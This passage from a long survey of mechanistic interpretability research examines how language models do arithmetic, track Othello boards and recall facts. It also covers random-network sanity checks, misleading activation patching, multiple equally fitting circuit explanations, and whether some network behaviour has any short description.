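Only 164 fits all four rules, although no single rule picks it out. Without the "even" rule, 164 would tie with 169. Removing one rule should therefore cause some mistakes on the sums that rule covers without destroying the ability to add.

When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on the sums that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, while accuracy on other sums fell less. They then chose neurons for each sum using only the rules that should apply to it. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public snapshots from its training, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined. They found no sign that the rules had replaced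 an earlier method.

The models' accuracy varied a great deal.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The two weaker models look better at division partly because the answer, rounded down, is 0 for half of the division prompts.

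### Helices, rough sizes and last digits

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a much tidier conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models represent a number by its place on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The number 17 is at position 1 on the first circle, 2 on the second, 7 on the third and 17 on the fourth. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix. It has nine coordinates for each number a: the number itself and, for each period T,

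cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

They tested this on GPT-J by patching in the nine-coordinate approximation instead of the original activations. At the best layer, the approximation had 86% of the effect of the originals. An approximation built from the nine directions that account for most of the variation in the activations had only 73% of the effect.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models then add by turning each circle, as in the clock account of small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices together, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines the helices, which was also a problem for the clock account. The sum's helix explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think this model probably uses a modified method.

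Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, adds numbers using two parallel pathways. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the total at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" indicates that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the output changed to 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91.

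The "6 plus 9" feature is narrow for a mathematical reason. In the method that the researchers used, a feature is active when a contribution from the first number, u(a), plus a contribution from the second, v(b), is above zero. (Any fixed threshold can be included in u.) For any such feature,

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so the network can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step and has to compute narrower features first.

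These narrow features can still be useful in many places. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The year before the journal began ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5.

### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that reads the circle with period 2 can distinguish odd from even, and one that reads the circle with period 10 can respond to a last digit. Many of Nikankin and colleagues' rules are what we would expect from neurons that read from a helix. The match is incomplete, because Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 95, which a few circles can't describe.

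The length of an account also depends on its level of description. Kantamneni and Tegmark's algorithm takes a few lines to state, but they also fitted a formula with 27 adjustable numbers to each of GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons. That comes to about 124,000 numbers, or a million bits at eight bits each, while a table of the answers to all 10,000 sums they studied would take about 76,000 bits. Even with that many numbers, the fitted formulas gave only about 75% of the performance of the real neurons.

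The studies also set different tasks. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right when the numbers were below 100 and the prompt told it to output only a number. It got 23% right in Nikankin and colleagues' test, which used numbers up to 300 and gave no instruction. Nikankin and colleagues analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly, but those still covered a wider range of numbers.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that both accounts can be partly right. It identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer, that fall into groups by period. Each group computes the sum on its own circle. Removing all 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons instead cut it only to 86%. Two of the 28 track odd and even. Without those two, the model gave more probability to the numbers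 next to the right answer, as we would expect from the points table.

These neurons are part of the base-10 mechanism that the model reuses for months, weekdays and hours. To answer "what month is six months after August?", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions into ordinary sums, the model output numbers such as 14 and never a month. Even when the activations came from month questions it had answered wrongly, the model output the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of those mistakes came from the conversion and not from the addition.

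Goodfire's own summary of the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, reports that the researchers could change the model's answers by moving it round the circles only after enlarging the circles to many times their normal size. Something else in the model therefore probably carries part of the sum. Feucht and colleagues also leave open how later layers convert the sum into an answer, and Nikankin and colleagues' 3,200 neurons include some in those layers. Perhaps the addition is compact but producing the answer takes a long list of narrow rules.

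### Local rules on an Othello board

In the board game Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's pieces by placing a piece at one end when they already have one at the other. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Although the model never receives a picture of the board, a simple classifier can read from its activations whether each square is empty, belongs to the player about to move or belongs to the opponent. Changing those activations also changes which moves the model predicts.

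It was less clear how the network keeps track of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on a forum, concludes that the network probably uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one of these rules. If a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it.

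The report also looked at how the network finds legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of pieces that make a move legal, and 610 neurons each detected a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Such neurons in three middle layers covered 75% of the patterns. Removing one of the neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of only 1.5%, so no single neuron in these layers is very important. Removing one in the last layer raised the probability by 15%, which suggests that those neurons lower the probability of their moves.

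This long list follows from a one-sentence rule: a move is legal if a straight line from the square played passes over one or more of the opponent's pieces and then reaches one of the player's own. There are 168 such lines in each of the four directions along rows and columns and 91 in each of the four diagonal directions, for a total of 4 × 168 + 4 × 91 = 1,036.

A commenter on the report argued that a list with a short generating rule may be an algorithm that runs in parallel, since an ordinary program that checked the same patterns one after another would still count as following an algorithm. Another commenter pointed out that the obvious way to work out the board, replaying the game move by move, takes up to 60 sequential steps, while Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so the network may have to do many of the steps in parallel.

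This argument works for the legal-move patterns, but nobody has given a similar generating rule for the network's board-tracking rules. The evidence for the board-tracking rules is also weaker. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) describes a project whose author proposed and then disproved a theory of how the network decides which pieces change sides. The author considers this possible mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules.

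### Facts that share no rule

Lists of facts usually have no rule that generates them. Nothing in the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, and knowing Jordan's sport doesn't help predict the next athlete's. Suppose 1,500 athletes are divided evenly among three sports and their names give no clues. Any description of who plays what then takes at least 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,377, bits on average. An accurate account of a model that has stored these facts must include a table of that size or something equivalent.

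*Fact Finding* (2023), a study by a team at Google DeepMind, examined a lookup table in Pythia 2.8B that matches athletes to their sports, using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The team traced the lookup to the early layers, which combine the parts of an athlete's name and add information about the sport. A simple classifier can then read the sport from the activations. Later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

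The team could not explain how the neurons in those early layers perform the lookup. One idea was that individual neurons recognise particular full names and add the matching sport directly, but the evidence went against the simple version of this. The team suggested that researchers might have to treat such a lookup as a black box with known inputs and outputs. That seems reasonable, because a network that only has to match arbitrary names with arbitrary sports does not need meaningful steps in between, so there may not be any.

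Later work at Anthropic made more progress on the steps around the lookup. In a small model completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the researchers found one pathway that favours sports in general and another that goes from Jordan's name to basketball. Suppressing either pathway strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other pathway. But a complicated mixture of features still supplied the information about Jordan. The best available account of factual recall is a short procedure attached to a table, and researchers understand the procedure much better than how the network stores the table.

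### Whether a long list is an explanation

*The Heuristics Hypothesis* (2024), a forum post, argues that researchers should accept lists of this kind and look for heuristics instead of features. A heuristic here is a small function that a person can understand, such as "if the input is Michael Jordan, add 'professional basketball player'". By the post's standard, any list will do if people can understand it and it meets Wang and colleagues' three criteria for circuits.

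Explaining a single output might take between a thousand and a million heuristics, according to a guess in the post. At one minute each, reading a thousand would take about 17 hours, and a million about eight years of full-time work. The post suggests using language models to sort through them. Even without an overview, a list of the heuristics could help an auditor notice that a model had reached an ordinary answer in an unusual way.

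One objection is that nobody understands something by reading a million rules about it. The post itself raises a related objection, that we can break any computation into simple pieces if there is no limit on the number of heuristics, so no finding could refute the hypothesis. The post's reply is that people might fail to understand the pieces, which would count against the hypothesis. This reply isn't enough, because the complete trace of a network's calculations also consists of pieces that anyone can understand.

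A better standard is whether the rules also apply to other inputs. The post concedes that a list of rules for one output may reveal nothing about what the model would do with a different input, and such a list is hardly better than the trace. The rule "6 plus 9 ends in 5" is much better because it applies to hundreds of two-digit sums and to a journal citation. A few thousand such rules could be a good explanation, even if nobody can keep them all in mind. A list of facts explains less because each entry covers only one case, but we still learn from it that there is no general method to look for.

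### Telling a long list from an undiscovered rule

A long list of narrow rules or stored facts may only mean that nobody has found the general rule yet. Multiplication modulo 113 looked messy until Nguyen reordered the numbers. Researchers can look for signs of an undiscovered rule by measuring how much longer the description gets as it covers more inputs. The table compares three ways to describe addition.

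| Description | Numbers from 0 to 99 | Numbers from 0 to 999 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed answers | 10,000 entries | 1,000,000 entries | 100 times |
| Range rules, each covering 30 answers | 7 rules | 67 rules | About 10 times |
| Column method | One procedure | The same procedure | None |

If an account can cover many more inputs without getting longer or less accurate, that is strong evidence of a general rule. An account that grows in proportion to the number of inputs, like the table of athletes, suggests separate entries. Range rules fall in between. The arithmetic studies above don't show which pattern language models follow, because they all use numbers short enough to fit in a single token.

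If a description gets longer as the task grows, that is weaker evidence against a short rule than a constant length is evidence for one. Enlarging an Othello board from 8 × 8 to 10 × 10 would increase the list of legal-move patterns from 1,036 to 2,256, but the one-sentence rule that generates them would stay the same. Someone with only the list would wrongly conclude that no short description existed.

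A model's errors can also help test whether it works from a list of rules. If it does, it should fail where few rules apply or the rules that apply are weak. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rule neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the errors. The rules' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on those prompts, which is weak evidence that the model works from such rules.

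GPT-J's errors have a clearer pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% were exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, but the errors didn't fit that explanation. They trace the pattern to the model's final scores for possible answers, which tend to rise and fall every 10 numbers. But a model with strong last-digit rules and weak range rules would make the same mistakes, so the pattern doesn't show which account is right. A more useful test would be to use the strengths of a model's rules to predict which sums it will get wrong, before running those sums.

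The prediction is easier to make for stored facts, since a model should guess when it has no entry for a name. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although Batkin is not a known athlete. If the entries are separate, researchers should also be able to change what a model has stored about one athlete without changing its answers about others. In contrast, removing the two odd-and-even neurons in Llama-3.1-8B affected answers across a whole task.

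## Random networks and several explanations that fit equally well

Researchers can check an interpretability method by running it on a transformer with random weights, which has learned no facts, rules or circuits. If the method still returns a convincing explanation, then a convincing explanation of a trained network is weak evidence of what that network has learned.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests produce about 50 false alarms.

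*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem with deeper causes. It cites studies in which saliency maps (which mark the important parts of an input), sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits produced plausible explanations of random networks. In its own example, a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations) was trained on activations from BERT, an older language model, with random weights, and could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

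Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove this result, because the information is in the activations. Random weights scramble the words of a review but rarely give two different words similar activations. The probe can therefore learn which scrambled patterns correspond to "terrible" and which to "wonderful", even though BERT itself hasn't computed the review's sentiment.

The paper's remedy is to compare a trained network with random ones instead of with chance. Researchers apply the same method to B random copies of the network and calculate

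p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just low enough for the 5% threshold.

This test changed the conclusions of some standard probing experiments. Every layer of trained BERT beat chance at recognising sentiment, but no layer was distinguishable from 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A third experiment tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M. The input vectors for the place names accounted for about 45% of the variation before any layer had run. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the last trained layers did clearly better than that. Only this improvement over random layers is evidence that the model's layers have learned something about location.

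Researchers can rule out other explanations with comparisons that shuffle the labels, randomise a single layer or use a partly trained copy. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

### Features in untrained transformers

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether its dictionary entries have clear meanings. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether entries have clear meanings only when the model is trained. They compared Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights against three random versions of each. One was the model before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, keeping the trained word vectors in one and randomising them in the other. As a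 control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared.

To score an entry, a language model wrote a description from examples that activated the entry, then used that description to tell correctly highlighted words from wrongly highlighted ones. Across samples of 100 entries per autoencoder, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones and far better than the control. Most measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations were also broadly similar.

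The control, which removes the consistency of word vectors, suggests why. Many entries in the random models responded to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". These entries are easy to describe and require no learning, because a word's vector stays recognisable after passing through random layers.

Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. An entry that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained model had entries that responded to many words and still had accurate descriptions, a difference that an average score doesn't show.

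Heap and colleagues originally called the paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. They later changed the title to fault the scores instead, and they now say the result doesn't imply that autoencoders fail to learn meaningful features from trained models. That seems the fairer conclusion, since the autoencoders found different things in trained and random models.

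### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 while restricting some parts of the autoencoders to random values. In the most successful version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

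| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These numbers are less damning than they look, because a limit of 0.8 leaves a lot of room to learn. Suppose an entry starts at right angles to a real feature. It can become a mixture of 0.8 times its starting direction and 0.6 times the feature's direction and stay within the limit, which gives it a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6. These two measures can therefore distinguish a trained dictionary from a fully random one.

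Recognising a concept from one entry is a much weaker test. At one setting, completely fixed directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. With 73,728 entries to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variation. The best recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders in general.

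### Interventions that open an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that interventions can mislead when researchers patch a chosen direction instead of a whole component. This can happen even though interventions test what a network does with its activations, which should make them more reliable.

Their simplest example is a network that returns its input, x. It has three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The input reaches the output only through h₃, because h₁ isn't connected to the output and h₂ is connected but always zero.

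Suppose we copy activity from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. Position along this direction depends on the sum h₁ + h₂, which is 5 in the first run and 1 in the second. The patch raises the sum by 4 without changing the difference h₁ − h₂, so it adds 2 to each. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

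The patch used a difference in h₁, which normally has no effect, to switch on h₂, which is normally inactive. The output is still exactly what we would expect if this direction carried x. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone does nothing.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the name task. They studied a layer of units between the heads that pass on the repeated name's position and the heads that use it. They used optimisation to find the single direction in this layer that best switched the position. Patching this direction reduced the right name's lead by 47%, although patching the whole layer did not reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

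A direction in the activations that pass between layers did much better on the same check. Patching it reduced the lead by 141%, enough to put the wrong name ahead on average, and patching it without its irrelevant part still reduced the lead by 128%. The method can therefore work, but researchers need checks like these to know when it has. The misleading direction was about as simple as an explanation can be, and it partly passed the test that researchers had used to find it.

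Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded a similar point about their three-value network, where a different choice of axes makes the suspicious direction the one that carries the signal, but they argue that a real transformer is different because the new axes would have to mix separate components.

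Either way, researchers can use the direction to change GPT-2's output. But they would probably look in the wrong layer if they used it to find where GPT-2 normally stores the position.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Suppose an explanation has passed all of these checks. Others may pass them too, in which case the evidence does not identify one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise by treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher has to specify the questions that an explanation should answer, such as what the output will be after certain interventions, as well as which explanations are allowed and how to measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

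L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures the difference between two answers. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences that the researcher has agreed not to count.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on networks small enough for an exhaustive search. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

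The researchers first listed every circuit that gave the right answers on its own, and every way of reading each circuit's units as logic gates that fitted their activations. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 536 readings each, more than 45,000 in total. They then started from two candidate formulas and looked for units that responded to patching exactly as each formula predicted. Both formulas fitted, in a total of 159 places.

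Larger networks had many more explanations.

| Units per hidden layer | Median number of circuit readings | Median number of places where a formula fits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had only one place where a formula fitted. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but this number stopped falling after four gates. Training to a lower error made little difference. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

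These networks are tiny, and real tasks might leave less ambiguity. One piece of evidence against this is that a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Two readings of one circuit

One of the published "exclusive or" circuits shows where the extra readings come from. Two units, r and s, feed its output. Unit s has three levels of activation, but a logic gate uses only two values, so we have to decide whether the middle level counts as 0 or 1.

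| Inputs | Activation of s | s if middle counts as 1 | s if middle counts as 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Middle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | High | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the middle level counts as 1, s means "the inputs are not both 1". This is not the answer, so the answer has to come from r, which we can read as "the inputs are equal". The output is then "not r". If the middle level counts as 0, s means "exactly one input is 1", and the output copies s.

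Both readings give the right output and fit every activation, but they differ on which unit the output uses. Neither is clearly simpler. Copying s is simpler than negating r if only negation counts as a step, but the two are equally simple if copying counts too. Changing r and s separately would be more useful, because it would show which one affects the output. The output may well depend on both, in which case neither reading is right.

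### When the simplest explanations tie

In a second example, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, units A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A alone, B alone, and A with B all reproduce the output perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B exactly tied. Since swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

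An intervention can tell these explanations apart. If we set A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, but it would stay at 0 if B were the whole circuit. The same test on B rules out A alone, so only the explanation with both A and B remains. As with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, preferring small circuits meant leaving out part of the right answer. Kelly's rule of suspending judgement in ties would at least have avoided an arbitrary choice between A and B.

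The paper uses such cases to distinguish two reasons that many explanations can fit. If the researcher allows very flexible explanations, restricting them to simple ones is a sensible remedy. If the network has several pathways that could each perform the task, researchers need more interventions instead. Adding interventions can rule out perfect explanations, if any exist, but can't add new ones. However, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways of a large network.

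Simplicity did not single out one explanation in the exhaustive searches either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* asks whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

The large counts also exaggerate the disagreement. In one network, four of 56 possible formulas fitted. Two of them were

"not (A and B), and (A or B)"

"not ((A and B) or not (A or B))".

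These two formulas always give the same result, and the search placed them on the same units. A unit that computes "A and B" in one formula computes "not (A and B)" in the other, so the formulas differ only in which activations count as 0 and which as 1. It would be odd to call them rival accounts of how the network works. But each formula also fitted with a different unit computing "or", which is a real difference in where the calculation happens.

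### One explanation, a useful one or a group

Some researchers think that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. They need identifiability, because otherwise they could find the right algorithm but be unable to tell it from others that fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that stricter tests might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out.

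Others think that an explanation only needs to predict and control behaviour. Physics offers some support, since Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to this view, but points out that testing whether an explanation is useful also requires a comparison with random networks. The view works best when people will use an explanation only in conditions they have tested, because two explanations that agree on every test so far can still make different predictions about a new input, and then it matters which one is right.

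A compromise is to report the whole group of explanations that fit, as Kelly and Mayo-Wilson do with causal diagrams.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. This lets them ask whether two models work the same way without first describing how either one works.

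Their test makes variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour. It then measures how often a variant's activations are more like those of another variant of the same model than those of a variant of the other model. If the two models work alike, this should happen about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks using the same algorithm scored high. Pairs using different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score seems to capture degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

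They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task. The averages were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. If this holds up, researchers could study Pythia 160M and apply the result to Pythia 2.8B, which is about 17 times larger.

However, to make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts of each language model don't matter for the task, and they took this from published circuits. Their method therefore still requires finding a circuit, though not interpreting it, and an incomplete circuit could distort the scores. Equivalence also depends on the level of description. If an interpretation specifies only the outputs, every network with those outputs implements it, so two models can count as equivalent even if they have nothing else in common.

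## Whether some behaviour has no simple description at any level

When researchers can't explain something a network does, the behaviour may have no short description, one that no human could grasp, or one that people could grasp but that would take too much computation to find. In any of these cases, researchers would be wrong to assume, as they usually do, that an explanation exists and that somebody will find it.

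### Most tables have no shorter description

A counting argument shows that short descriptions are rare. There are 2ⁿ ways to fill in a table of n yes-or-no answers, and writing the answers out takes n bits. A description that saves more than k bits can have at most n − k − 1 bits. The number of strings of ones and zeros that short, including the empty string, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1.

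Each string describes at most one table, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ tables, or fewer than one in 2ᵏ, have a description more than k bits shorter than the table itself. For a table filled in by coin tosses, the chance that any description saves more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

The argument works for any language chosen before we see the table, including languages with concepts that nobody has thought of yet. It also applies to every level of description. A complete and accurate account of a network, whether it is about weights, features, circuits or an algorithm, determines the network's answers, so it also describes the table of answers. If the table has no short description, no complete and accurate account at any level can be short.

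### Networks that memorise random labels

Networks can learn such tables. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to the 50,000 training photos in CIFAR10, a standard collection of photos in ten categories, and trained ordinary image networks on them without changing any settings.

| Network | Labels | Right on training photos | Right on new photos |
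|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.1% |
| AlexNet | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |

Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on true ones. A larger network learned 95% of a million random labels drawn from a thousand categories.

The random CIFAR10 labels take about 166,000 bits to write out (50,000 × log₂ 10). By the counting argument, the chance that some description is at least 1% shorter is below one in 2¹⁶⁰⁰. An accurate account of what this network does with its training photos must therefore contain a table of about that length.

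The mechanism could still be easy to understand. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with two layers and 2n + d weights can give any n inputs any labels, where d is the number of values in each input. The construction first turns each input into a single number, z. Suppose three photos become 1, 2 and 3, and their labels are 5, 0 and 7. Writing max(z, 0) for "z, or zero if z is negative", the output is

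5 max(z, 0) − 10 max(z − 1, 0) + 12 max(z − 2, 0).

Only the first unit is active for the first photo, so its weight is 5. The second unit switches on above 1 and corrects the output for the second photo without changing the output for the first. The third does the same for the third photo. The method is easy to understand, but the list of corrections is as long as the list of labels. As with stored facts about athletes, the best explanation is a short procedure plus a long table.

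A table of labels can look random and still have a short description. If a computer program generated all 50,000 labels from a 64-bit starting number, the program and that number are a short description of them, though nobody could expect to find it by studying the labels.

### How much generalisation proves

One reply is that useful networks differ because they also get new cases right. The networks that memorised random labels did no better than chance on new photos. A network can beat chance only if it has picked up some regularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility and say that networks generalise to the extent that they learn the structure in their training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that when a network groks, its description length typically falls, as if it had replaced memorised examples with something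 more compact.

This reply is right, but it shows only that there is some regularity. One network can also contain both kinds of learning. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks learned the remaining pattern and memorised the exceptions. We also can't assume that networks are limited to simple rules by their design. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that networks with such a limit would have failed to fit the random labels.

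We can estimate how much regularity the Inception network learned. The true label of a new photo takes 3.3 bits to record. If the reader already has the network's guess, which is right 85.8% of the time, a correction takes about 1 bit on average, so the network saves about 2.3 bits per photo. Its 1.65 million weights take about 13 million bits at eight bits each, so the savings exceed the length of the network itself only after nearly six million photos. The regularity is real, but on this estimate it could still take millions of bits to state. A network that generalises is itself a description of the regularity, but generalisation doesn't guarantee that a shorter description exists.

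A network whose behaviour can be described in one line may still have a mechanism that is hard to understand. The clearest example is *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, published in January 2026. Several of these networks take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
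|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

ARC has a demanding test for full understanding of a network. An explanation must let researchers estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. They then measure how surprising each finding is in bits and add these up. A weight being positive counts as one bit, since it could have been negative, and two quantities agreeing to within one part in 2¹¹ counts as 11 bits. The total should be no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. For the smallest network, the total was 40 bits, which ARC considers about right.

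In the largest network, ARC worked out the role of five of the 16 neurons. One of them tracks the largest number before the latest one. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and checking every case separately would take more bits than the weights. "It finds the second-largest number" is a good short description of what the network does, but nobody has found a comparably short description of how it does so. One may still exist, but the difficulty already appears in a network with 432 weights, and large language models have billions.

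### The training recipe as the only short description

Perhaps we can describe the training briefly, but not the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights that nobody can summarise. Barez and colleagues similarly write in their 2026 survey that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

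Lillicrap and Kording think some behaviour has no simple description because the tasks themselves are complex. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for perfect play in Go, and any short list would leave out a lot of information. Recognising everyday objects is similar, because it depends on many facts that don't follow from general rules. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and one in a famous song is red. Lillicrap and Kording infer that a network that recognises such objects has to contain much of this detail, so a compact model of the network couldn't do the same task.

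The argument is persuasive about the total length of the description but weaker against partial accounts, since a network can store arbitrary facts about balloons and still use a simple mechanism to look them up. Its central comparison also omits the training data, which the code needs to produce a trained network. The CIFAR10 photos take about 1.2 billion bits, some 90 times as much as the Inception network's weights at eight bits each, so the recipe is short only for somebody who already has the photos. For a task like modular addition, a rule generates the data, and the whole recipe, including the starting random numbers, would fit on a page.

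Even then, the recipe doesn't explain how the resulting network works, just as someone can understand natural selection without knowing how a kidney works. It doesn't describe the steps between an input and an output. To find out what happens if we remove a neuron, we still have to train the network and try it. Networks trained on modular addition with the same code use different frequencies depending on their random starting weights, and nobody can find those frequencies by reading the code.

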